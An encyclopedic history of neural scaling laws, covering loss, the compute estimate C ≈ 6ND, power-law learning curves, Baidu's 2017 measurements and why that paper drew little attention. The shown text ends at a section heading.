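# The discovery and revision of neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

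## What a scaling law is, and what was known before 2017

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how a neural network's error falls as the network grows, as it trains on more data, or as its developers use more computing power to train it. Researchers derive these laws empirically by training networks at different scales and fitting a curve to their errors. They then use the curve to predict the errors of networks that nobody has trained yet. Developers of large language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) use these forecasts to decide how big a model to build and how much text to train it on. Most of the history falls between 2017 and 2022. Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured the curves across several kinds of task in 2017. A group led from MIT combined model size and data in one formula in 2019, OpenAI turned the laws into a rule for allocating compute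 in 2020, and DeepMind corrected that rule in 2022.

### Size, data, loss and compute

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the model's size. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to improve the network's predictions. Before a language model trains on text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of training tokens is D.

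The usual measure of error is the loss, the average penalty on a model's predictions for data it has not seen. For a language model, the penalty at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, and a probability of one quarter gives a penalty of about 1.39. A model that gave the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the size OpenAI used in 2020, would have a loss of about 10.8.

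Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it by counting. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. So each token costs about 6N operations, and a whole training run costs

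C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate omits some computation that depends on how much text the model reads at once. This computation was a small share of the total for the models OpenAI studied. N also excludes the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which would take about 33 hours on hardware that sustains 10^15 operations a second. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes the same number of operations, as does training one with half a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. The formula does not predict which of the three would reach the lowest loss.

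### Power laws and the floor beneath them

Most scaling laws are power laws. If loss follows a power law in data, then

L = a × D^(−α),

where a and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Multiplying D by a fixed factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log D, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why the plots in this field nearly always have logarithmic axes: a power law shows up as a straight line, and one can extend a straight line with a ruler. (Some papers quote the exponent with its minus sign and some without. −0.07 and 0.07 describe the same slope.)

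The exponent determines how quickly loss falls as the dataset grows. Suppose loss is proportional to D^−0.07. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.07, or about 0.85, which is a 15% reduction. A hundred times the data reduces the loss by 28%, and halving it would take about 20,000 times the data. The table compares these figures with those for steeper exponents.

| Exponent | Loss left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the loss |
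|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 32% | 4 times |
| −0.35 | 45% | about 7 times |
| −0.07 | 85% | about 20,000 times |

The two steep rows are the classic theoretical predictions. The other two mark the range that Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported from real applications in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017).

A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually carry the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Real text is not perfectly predictable, since many sentences have several reasonable next words, and real image collections contain wrong labels. A more realistic formula adds a constant:

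L = E + a × D^(−α).

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited model size and data. When only the data grows and the model stays fixed, the curve levels off at a higher loss, because the constant then also includes the loss from whatever the model is too small to learn. On logarithmic axes, the line now flattens as the loss approaches the constant.

A floor reduces the improvement that more data brings. If a model has a loss of 3.0 and the floor is 1.7, only the remaining 1.3 can shrink. With the same exponent of −0.07, ten times the data reduces the 1.3 to about 1.11 and the total loss to 2.81. That is a fall of a little over 6%, compared with 15% if there were no floor. Someone who fitted a straight line to points near that loss would get a slope of about −0.03 and conclude that data helps less than it does. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning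 Curves*, a review of several decades of such measurements, advise allowing for a nonzero floor in many problems. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their main laws without one, though they noted that the loss must flatten out eventually.

Viering and Loog also warn against treating the power law as a law of nature. They conclude that no single shape describes all learning curves. A power law fits many of them well, but an exponential fits some better, and in some cases a learning method gets worse with more data.

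### Three claims that need separate evidence

People discussing "scaling laws" often conflate three claims that rest on different experiments. The first is that error falls predictably as the amount of training data grows. Researchers test this by training models on increasingly large slices of a dataset and plotting each model's error against the amount of data, which gives a learning curve. The second is that error falls predictably as the model grows, which they test by varying model size, N, while keeping data plentiful. The third is that a fixed compute budget has a best split between model size and data, called the compute-optimal allocation.

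A fixed compute budget fixes the product of model size (N) and training data (D), so doubling the model means halving the text. Whether that trade lowers the loss depends on which of the two is limiting the model. Separate curves for size and data, each measured while the other is abundant, do not show this. Finding the best split requires a formula that includes both quantities, or a set of training runs that use the same compute but divide it differently. OpenAI and DeepMind agreed that loss falls smoothly with size and with data, but they reached different rules. OpenAI's 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into larger models, while DeepMind's 2022 correction grew size and data in equal proportion.

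### Learning curves before deep learning

The claim about data is by far the oldest. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people memorise lists of nonsense syllables. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of an aircraft factory's cumulative output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction, which is a power law. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that several fields discovered the learning curve independently, each under its own name, and that neural scaling laws are the latest instance. In Novikov's model the shape of the curve depends mainly on the environment. Error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but it can fall as a power law if there is a long tail of rare ones.

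Viering and Loog point out that Ebbinghaus and the researchers who studied factory productivity measured performance on a repeated task, whereas a learning curve in machine learning measures performance on new examples. They trace theoretical work on the machine learning kind back to at least 1965.

By the early 1990s, theory predicted specific exponents. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, used a simplifying approximation to derive how error should fall with the number of examples, t. With noiseless examples and a machine that gives definite answers, error falls as t^−1 if exactly one setting of the parameters is correct, and as t^−2 if a whole region of settings is. With noisy examples, error falls as t^−1/2 for a machine that gives definite answers. For a machine that gives probabilistic answers, it falls as t^−1 towards a constant floor. The exponents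 −1/2 and −1 recurred, though other assumptions gave different values. Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, derived an exponent of −2/3 for a method that directly minimises its mistakes.

Some of this work already used the term "scaling laws". In the mid-1990s Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used a parallel supercomputer to test what they called universal asymptotic scaling laws. The formula they tested predicted that a network with m parameters, trained on t examples, would have an error equal to a floor plus m/(2t). For a network of 108 parameters, the predicted slope against 1/t was 54, and they measured 57. For one of 212 parameters, the prediction was 106 and the measurement was 104. The formula held only when there were far more examples than parameters. With fewer examples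 the error fell faster than 1/t, and for their largest networks, of up to 256 parameters, even 32,768 examples were too few for the formula to hold.

The parameter count is in the numerator of that formula, so a bigger network does worse on the same number of examples. *A universal theorem on learning curves*, from the University of Tokyo, also has error rising with size. It shows that for noiseless yes-or-no classifiers of any architecture, its measure of error scales as the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. In modern scaling laws, by contrast, larger models do better. The difference arises because Müller and colleagues assumed that the examples came from a "teacher" network of the same design as the network in training. The learner could therefore always represent the right answer, and extra parameters only added quantities to estimate, so nobody could have derived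 the benefits of larger models from that assumption.

The older theory also did not explain the small exponents seen in real applications. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues offered a reason in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). If the model stays fixed while data grows without limit, the excess loss shrinks as 1/D for any architecture, much as the older theory predicted. If the network has far more parameters than there are examples, its performance is limited by how finely the examples cover the space of possible inputs. In a space of d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. This relation held well for artificial data of known dimension and less clearly for standard image collections.

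### From theory to large datasets

An early practical use of learning curves was to choose which classifiers to train on a full database when each run took a lot of computation. For this purpose, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories modelled test error in *Learning Curves* (1993) as a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples and a is the error floor. They modelled training error as rising towards the same floor from below. Subtracting training error from test error cancels the floor and leaves a straight line on logarithmic axes, which made the extrapolation easy to check by eye.

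Cortes and colleagues gave their main demonstration on a new network for reading handwritten digits. After training it on up to 12,000 examples, they extrapolated to the full 60,000 and predicted less than half the error of LeNet, the established network. That prediction justified three weeks of training, and the resulting error was close to the forecast. Laboratories now use scaling laws in much the same way, but at a far larger scale and not for data alone. Cortes and colleagues also found that harder tasks had smaller exponents as well as higher floors, which the theory did not account for.

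Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft Research. Before inventing new methods, they tested what more data would do, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. Their task was choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could assemble a training set of one billion words, a thousand times larger than any before it for this problem. They trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of it. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of words, all the way to a billion.

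In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill illustrated why the axes matter. On ordinary axes up to one million words, the curve for the best method then known seemed to be levelling off, but the longer curves showed no levelling off. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best with one million, and a method that ranked near the top at a million words ranked last at a billion. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between better algorithms and bigger datasets. They did not raise the later budget question about model size. They reported only that the learned models grew with the data, which they treated as a storage problem.

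The comparable study for images came out in July 2017, a few months before Baidu's. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used a Google collection of 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. The standard public dataset, ImageNet, had stayed at about one million images for over five years. The researchers trained versions of a network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then adapted each version to finding and outlining objects in other pictures. They reported that scores on those tasks rose logarithmically with the amount of data.

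Hestness and colleagues called that conclusion curious, since they expected a power law in the error. The two are hard to tell apart over so short a range. With an illustrative exponent of −0.07, thirty times the data leaves 79% of the original error under the power law and 76% under a logarithmic line that starts with the same slope, a gap too small to detect from four points on a graph. Far outside that range the two diverge, because the logarithmic line reaches zero error at about 1.6 million times the data and then goes negative. Hestness and colleagues also read Banko and Brill's curves as an apparent power law in the error.

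Sun and colleagues came closer than Banko and Brill to connecting data with model size. On one object-detection benchmark, training on the 300 million images instead of ImageNet raised a 50-layer network's score by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network's by 3 points. An earlier group had trained on 100 million Flickr images and seen detection scores level off. Sun and colleagues suspected that the Flickr images were less varied and had noisier labels, but they gave more weight to the possibility that the earlier group's networks had been too small to benefit.

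## Baidu's 2017 measurements

Sun and colleagues had suspected that a large dataset helps only if the network is big enough to use it. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory avoided that problem by searching for the best network size for each amount of data. They published their results for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in December 2017. The work grew out of an observation about speech.

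### The speech result behind the study

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Baidu, describes a system that transcribed English and Mandarin speech. To see how much their unusually large dataset mattered, they trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of the English recordings. Its word error rate on ordinary recordings was 29.2% with 120 hours of training speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with the full 12,000 hours. On noisy recordings, the corresponding rates were 51.0%, 23.0%, and 13.6%.

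Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law in which error falls by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. The second tenfold increase fits that description, but the first cut the error by more than half, so the proportional improvement was already shrinking. An error floor could cause this, and so could a network with too few parameters. In a separate test on the full dataset, enlarging one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut its error from 10.6% to 7.8%, which suggests that network size played a part.

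Greg Diamos, who worked on both papers, recalled what came next in Nutanix's podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024). Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the laboratory, had run sweeps over the speech system's settings, and one of his plots showed quality improving along a simple curve as the model and the data grew. After the project succeeded, Diamos took charge of about 40 researchers and decided to find out whether the pattern was real. They spent about a year trying to reproduce it on other tasks and, in his words, "absolutely could not break it". (He was speaking more than six years later and placed the paper in 2016, so the details may be a little off.)

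### How the measurements worked

Hestness and colleagues followed much the same procedure for each task:

1. Choose a leading network design and reproduce its published result.
2. Shuffle the dataset and cut it into training sets, or shards, each about twice the size of the one before, so that the series spans a factor of 100 to 1,000. Keep a separate validation set that overlaps with none of them, and score every network on it.
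3. Switch off techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, because they might limit how much the network can learn.
4. On the smallest shard, train networks with different numbers of layers and different widths, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
5. Move to the next shard, estimate the range of sizes likely to suit it, and search that range at random. In most cases, also adjust the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update).
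6. Plot the lowest error for each shard against the shard's size. Then plot the winning network's parameter count in the same way.

The repeated searches required a lot of computation. Producing the paper's data took roughly 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that researchers use to train neural networks), and the longest single runs took up to six weeks. The largest networks often did not fit in a GPU's memory.

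In their translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues first tried to reproduce the exponent of −0.5 from the older theory. An appendix illustrates this exponent with a fair coin. An estimate of the coin's odds from counting flips is off by about 4 percentage points on average after 100 flips and 2 points after 400. For translation, they trained networks of two fixed sizes, 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. Each network's error fell along a power law towards a floor, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. When they instead searched for the best network for each shard, the straight part of the curve became longer, but its exponent was only about −0.128.

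That drop is smaller than it looks. The fixed-size exponents describe only the error above a floor, while the −0.128 describes the total error, and including the floor makes the curve look shallower.

### The exponents

The text models were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Most were LSTMs, the standard recurrent design at the time, and some were recurrent highway networks, which do more computation between steps. The image models were ResNets, deep networks with connections that skip layers. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

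| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 74% | about 220 times |
| Word language models | Loss per word | −0.066 | 86% | about 36,000 times |
| Character language models | Loss per character | −0.094 | 81% | about 1,600 times |
| Image classification | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 49% | about 9 times |
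| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | about 10 times |

The rows use different measures of error, which affects the exponents. For the same image networks, the exponent was −0.309 for how often the first guess was wrong, −0.488 for how often all of the top five guesses were wrong, and −0.350 for the loss. Language and images still differ when both are measured by loss, with exponents of −0.066 for language and −0.350 for images.

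For word models, each 10% cut in the loss takes about five times as much data, because 5^−0.066 is roughly 0.9. A model trained on a billion words would need 25 billion to reduce its loss by 19%, and about 36 trillion to halve it.

That last figure is a long extrapolation. The word models were trained on between 0.1% and 40% of a public collection of about a billion words, a 400-fold range over which the fitted loss falls by only a third. The figure is also sensitive to small differences in the exponent. In the body of the paper, Hestness and colleagues give an exponent of −0.0656, within 1%, for both LSTMs and highway networks, but their appendix lists −0.070 for highway networks. With −0.070, halving the loss would take about 20,000 times the data instead of 36,000.

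A more basic problem with halving the loss is that the loss on text has a floor. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the curves to plan future hardware. They took 3.37 as the best loss per word at the time and set a target of 2.48, close to estimates of the lowest loss that English text allows. Half of 3.37 is about 1.69, well below that target, so on those estimates no amount of text would halve the loss. Their projection that reaching 2.48 would take 100 times the data is probably also too low, because it assumes that the line stays straight almost all the way to the floor.

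### Better designs moved the curve without tilting it

Hestness and colleagues compared several designs for word models. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones, but both gained equally from more data, and highway networks had nearly the same exponent. The two speech systems, which convert sound to text in different ways, had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. For character models, switching the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to Adam lowered the loss by about 5% throughout but moved the exponent only from −0.0936 to −0.0954. In an announcement republished by ETF Trends, Baidu called the shared exponents the most surprising finding.

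If two methods have the same exponent, using the better one has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant. Adam's 5% advantage was equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data, regardless of dataset size. If the better method had a steeper curve, its advantage would grow with the dataset, and a laboratory with enough data and compute would gain far more from it than could be measured in a small experiment.

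Later research supports Baidu's finding for modest changes to the model or training data. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs, compared with Baidu's 4.5 million. They tested the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in June 2017 and most large language models now use. A single exponent fitted Transformers of several shapes and a hybrid that was part LSTM. Adding noise to the training text barely changed the exponent, but using machine-translated text could make it markedly worse.

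The finding seems to hold less well when the architecture changes completely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with Transformers of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. They found no such widening gap between SGD and Adam, or between a modern Transformer and one without the refinements made since 2017. Baidu compared only recurrent networks for language modelling, so its results could not have revealed the Transformer's growing advantage.

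Gundlach and colleagues measured the slope against compute, though, while Baidu measured it against data. Both results can be right, because a design that uses its parameters better could have a steeper slope against compute but not against data.

Researchers still disagree about how fixed the exponents are. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of current language models set the exponents, and that changes to data and architecture affect only the height of the curve. But Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, steepened the compute curve by adding layers to a Transformer partway through training. Their method needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer at 10^20 operations and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21. Ramani and Jain (2026) found in *On the Optimizer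 Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* that the optimiser can also change the exponent, in one case from about 0.12 to 0.31. They studied a simplified mathematical model and leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues sketched a typical learning curve with three regions. In the small-data region, the curve is flat because the network has too few examples to do better than guessing. Their image networks chose among 1,000 categories, and with fewer than about 25 images per category, the loss stayed near 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. In the power-law region that follows, more data improves performance predictably. In the last region, the curve flattens again as it approaches the irreducible error.

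They observed that last region only in toy problems. None of their real tasks reached it, so they could fit plain power laws, but for the same reason the fits don't show where the error floors lie.

Smaller networks levelled off at smaller amounts of training data. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours.

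Large networks were also harder to train well. The curve for word models began to drift above the line at 10% of the text collection, and the curve for character models at 2%. The researchers took this as a sign of poor settings, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. They recommended that others who see results above the line suspect the data or the training procedure.

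The advice is useful, but it makes the evidence for straight lines somewhat circular. Points above the line received more tuning than points on it, so the final results lie closer to a power law than they would have if every shard had received the same effort.

### The best model grows more slowly than the data

The second curve from each experiment showed that the best network's parameter count also grew as a power law of the amount of training data, with an exponent below 1. The exponent was about 0.69 for word models (two-layer LSTMs and highway networks), so ten times the data required about 4.9 times the parameters. For images it was 0.57, or about 3.7 times the parameters. For character models it was 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam. The networks trained with Adam also needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with SGD, which offsets some of the benefit of their lower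 loss.

Hestness and colleagues had expected exponents between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit came from theoretical estimates of how much a network can store. The argument for the upper limit is that a model whose parameters grew as fast as its training data would have no advantage over storing the data. They also used Banko and Brill's results to estimate an exponent of 0.72 for two methods that were not neural networks.

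"Best" here means the lowest error on a given amount of data, regardless of how much compute training takes. In a short follow-up, *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos stopped each run when its validation loss reached its minimum. They found that once a network was large enough to reach the lowest loss, making it larger hardly changed the result. So the curve is better read as a guide to the smallest network that can make full use of a dataset. The exponents that OpenAI and DeepMind later reported instead describe the best size for a fixed amount of compute.

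### Recommendations and gaps

The main practical recommendation was to use the curves for planning. A company could estimate how much data a target accuracy requires before paying to collect it. Researchers could compare designs on small subsets of the data and then scale up the best one, since parallel curves would preserve the ranking. Hestness and colleagues warned that a badly configured network can do no better than guessing even with plenty of data. The later comparison of LSTMs with Transformers points to another risk, because a small test would have understated the Transformer's advantage.

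The Baidu researchers had found nothing that changed the exponent, but they thought changing it could bring immense gains, especially for language. Their suggestions for future work focused more on the data than on the network, including filtering the data and generating variations of existing examples.

Hestness and colleagues argued that faster chips bring predictable gains in accuracy because they let developers train larger models on more data. By the same reasoning, a shortcut such as low-precision arithmetic, which makes each calculation faster but less exact, might reduce accuracy at first but let developers recover the loss by using the extra speed to train on a larger scale. They also wanted better ways to divide a network among many processors, since memory had often been the obstacle.

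The paper contains no experiments with Transformers, which were only six months old. It also gives no formula for loss in terms of compute, but its two curves imply a rough one. If the size of the best word model grows as D^0.69, then one pass through the data takes compute C proportional to D^0.69 × D, or D^1.69. Loss falls as D^−0.066, so it falls as C^−0.039, and ten times the compute would reduce it by about 9%. This formula assumes the best model for each amount of data, so it is not a compute-optimal law.

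In 2019, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos supplied part of the missing account of compute. They counted 900 operations per parameter to train a character model on a sequence of 150 characters, or six per parameter per character. Kaplan and colleagues used the same factor of 6 the following year in C ≈ 6 × N × D. Ardalani and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer updates to reach their lowest loss, so a larger model does not necessarily take longer to train. Neither paper gave a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data.

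The 2017 method also did not predict how a particular planned network would perform. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Baidu had to search through large models to find the ones on its curve, which took a prohibitive amount of computation, and that it had not combined model size and dataset size in a single formula.

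In 2019, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos projected that a word model would need 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words of text to reach the target loss of 2.48. One pass through that text would take about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, or about 84 years on a single processor of the time. They worked out how to cut this to about a week by spreading the job over as many as 2,048 processors. They did not consider whether a network half the size, trained on twice as much text with the same amount of compute, would have reached a lower loss.

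## Why the Baidu paper drew little attention

Bloggers praised the Baidu paper within four months, companies took advice from it, and researchers working on the same question knew of it. But by the time scaling had become the industry's main strategy, most people credited the discovery of scaling laws to OpenAI's 2020 paper. Several explanations are plausible, and comparing the two papers helps to test them, because OpenAI's became famous despite some of the same supposed handicaps.

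### Who read it

Hestness and colleagues posted the paper online on 1 December 2017. In the announcement that ETF Trends republished, Baidu hoped the findings would "spark a broader conversation" among deep learning researchers about how to speed up progress. (ETF Trends is a site for people who invest in exchange-traded funds, which is not where those researchers usually talk.)

The discussion that followed was mostly among practitioners. Nathan Benaich, a technology investor, included the paper in his summary of AI news for the first quarter of 2018, where Adrian Colyer found it. Colyer wrote *The Morning Paper*, a blog that explained computer science research to programmers. On 28 March 2018 he called the paper "a really wonderful study" and thought it could affect some companies' strategies. KDnuggets, a data science site, reposted his review in May, and Linux.com linked to it. *New Evidence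 Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, a blog post by the medical imaging software company Aidoc, also mentions Colyer's coverage. Most of this attention goes back to Benaich's summary and Colyer's review, so the reposts are weak evidence that many researchers read the paper.

Colyer treated the central finding as familiar, writing that people had known for some time how much extra data helps and citing a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. He valued Baidu's measurements of the effect, which companies could use when deciding whether to collect more data. The paper advised testing designs on small datasets first, which he compared to the rule that a start-up should find a product people want before it expands.

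Colyer's review originally said that more data puts a model on an exponential path of improvement. A reader objected that a power law is not exponential. Under exponential improvement, each additional million examples would remove the same fraction of the error, whereas under a power law each additional million removes a smaller fraction than the last. Colyer agreed and corrected the sentence.

The authors also promoted the work, mostly to people who build computer systems. Hestness (2018) gave a talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, at an O'Reilly conference in San Francisco that September. He began with Baidu's products for recognising and generating speech, then turned to the scaling results. The organisers listed the talk under "platforms and infrastructure" and under text, language and speech. In February 2019 the team presented its follow-up,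 *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, in a session on big data at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text.

Specialists noticed the Baidu paper, published in 2017. Rosenfeld and colleagues criticised its method in 2019 while developing their own, and OpenAI's 2020 paper cites it. The 2017 paper reached engineers, managers and a few researchers who already cared about the question, but it did not become a common reference for people building language models.

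### It was only a preprint

As of May 2022, the paper's online record listed a single version and no journal or conference. Acceptance at a major machine learning conference would have given the paper a second round of publicity and its authors a chance to present it to researchers in the field. The record does not show whether a conference rejected the paper or Baidu never submitted it.

The Baidu paper's status as a preprint does little to explain the lack of attention, since OpenAI's 2020 paper was also a preprint. Machine learning researchers routinely read and cite preprints.

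The lack of a second version may have mattered more. Hestness and colleagues never added newer networks or a larger language experiment, so people who read the paper in 2019 found only results for models from 2017.

### The exponents for language looked discouraging

Hestness and colleagues wrote that the small exponents in their language results meant that "current language models will require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". Ten times the data roughly halved the errors of their image and speech models but cut the loss of their word models by only 14%. A manager choosing where to spend money could reasonably have concluded that language was the worst option.

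Reporting loss instead of perplexity contributed to this impression. Researchers at the time often reported a language model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, but Hestness and colleagues note in an appendix that they report the loss. The best loss per word at the time was 3.37, a perplexity of about 29, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely words. If ten times the data multiplies the loss by 0.86, the loss falls by 14%, to about 2.90, and the perplexity falls by 38%, to about 18.

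Small exponents cannot fully explain why the Baidu paper drew little attention. OpenAI also reported loss, and its exponent for data was about 0.095, compared with Baidu's 0.066 for words and 0.094 for characters. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's models predicted word pieces, but OpenAI's curve was also shallow. Many readers in 2020 still took it as a reason to build larger models. The two results were received differently less because of their slopes than because of how much people valued a lower loss.

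Colyer did not complain about the language exponents in 2018 either. He wrote one sentence about the word models, saying that different designs shared the same curve, and introduced the character results with hardly any comment. This is limited evidence, since someone who found the paper discouraging would probably not have written a blog post about it.

### Its networks were going out of date

Hardly anyone in early 2018 would have thought Baidu's results were obsolete, even though all of its language models were recurrent networks and the Transformer was already six months old. Colyer described the networks as state of the art. If Baidu was right that a better design lowers the curve without changing its slope, the main finding should have carried over to Transformers.

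The explanation becomes more plausible a year later, when language researchers were quickly abandoning recurrent networks. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, and GPT-2 were both Transformers. Someone planning a large Transformer in 2019 would have had to assume that curves from the older designs still applied.

Baidu's follow-up work did not help the paper gain attention. In the version of their paper posted in September 2019, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) urged hardware makers to pay more attention to recurrent networks. They wanted processors with much more memory and larger on-chip caches, and acknowledged that this ran counter to the designs then emerging. The recommendation would have been sensible if recurrent networks had remained the standard way to process text, but they did not, so hardware designers had little reason to act on it.

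There is no record of any researcher dismissing the 2017 paper for this reason. The dates fit a fall in interest during 2019, but they do not explain why the paper didn't get more attention in its first year.

### It was written as advice on data and hardware

The text much better supports the idea that the framing limited the audience. Hestness and colleagues introduced scaling as a "lower-risk complement" to the search for better network designs, which they said often depended on "unreliable epiphany". Much of their discussion of the curves' implications concerned debugging, deciding when to collect data, and designing chips. They said that simply scaling up data and models was likely to improve accuracy in many applications, but they presented this as a dependable way to improve existing products and did not suggest that a much larger language model might do new things.

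The Baidu researchers saw language models as components of other systems, which was typical at the time. They described them as important "model features" for speech recognition and translation. In a podcast interview transcribed on Connected Social Media, Diamos said that language models then served speech recognition "basically as a spell check". The researchers limited their word models to predicting the 10,000 most common words in their collection to save computation, and they judged the models by loss alone.

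The mixture of tasks also made data look like something a company has to buy. For speech, Baidu used 11,940 hours of recordings with transcripts. Image classifiers need pictures with labels, and translation systems need sentences in two languages. People have to produce these transcripts, labels and translations, so forecasting how much data is enough can save a lot of money. Language models don't need this work, because the next word in any text is already the answer. Hestness and colleagues grouped language modelling with translation as a task for which "very large labeled sets" were available, and did not discuss how much cheaper it would be to keep enlarging a collection of plain text.

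The authors' backgrounds may explain some of this emphasis. Hestness had a doctorate in computer architecture and worked at Baidu as a systems researcher, and Diamos had trained as a computer engineer. Their next papers moved further towards hardware. Ardalani and colleagues wrote their 2018 study of larger models to help people design the next generation of processors. The 2019 follow-up projected that, depending on the task, datasets would have to grow 33 to 971 times and models 6.6 to 456 times to reach the accuracy experts were aiming for. Its subtitle described these requirements as "computational challenges", though a laboratory with money to spend could have treated them as a plan for what to build.

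Readers largely accepted the paper's framing. Colyer discussed returns on data collection, Aidoc discussed project management, and the O'Reilly organisers put Hestness's talk with the sessions on infrastructure. These responses are good evidence that the framing influenced who read the paper and how they used it. It is unclear whether a bolder paper would have persuaded language researchers, since they would have had to believe in abilities that no model had yet shown.

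### Nobody had seen what a lower loss could buy

When OpenAI's scaling paper came out in 2020, GPT-2 already existed, and GPT-3 followed four months later. People could try a model with a lower loss and see that it wrote better and could do more tasks. Baidu had curves for language models but no product in which the improvement was obvious. A voice search that made fewer spelling mistakes was useful, but it would not have convinced many people to spend a hundred times as much on the next model.

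Diamos recalled in the interview that the group had found "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and knew at the time what that implied. The 2017 paper contains nothing so ambitious. The group may have been more cautious in print than in private, as researchers at a company often are. But Diamos was speaking after ChatGPT had become one of the most used services on the internet, which may have affected his memory of what the group believed in 2017.

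Widespread skepticism about scaling may also have worked against the Baidu paper. TIME reported in 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled people treating his company's faith in scaling as "heretical". Andrew Ng recalled in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024) that the prominent researcher Yoshua Bengio had advised him around 2008 to work on new algorithms instead of betting on scale. Ng went on to found Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, and later became Baidu's chief scientist. Attitudes had changed by May 2022, when the essayist Gwern Branwen described scaling in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* as a requirement for research on vision and language. He found the change striking even from the abstracts of papers.

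Altman and Ng had both bet on scale and turned out to be right, and people in that position tend to remember more opposition than there was. Ng's story is also set nine years before the Baidu paper. By July 2017, Google researchers were openly publishing results from 300 million images, so studying scale was hardly taboo. Few people believed that scale alone could take language models far beyond their uses at the time, but the Baidu paper did not make that claim.

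Cost may also have limited attention to the paper. Its 50 years of GPU time come to about 438,000 hours, or $1.3 million at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. Few university groups could have repeated the whole study, so fewer papers would have confirmed or extended it. But people read about OpenAI's experiments even though most universities could not have afforded those either.

### Baidu did not build the large model itself

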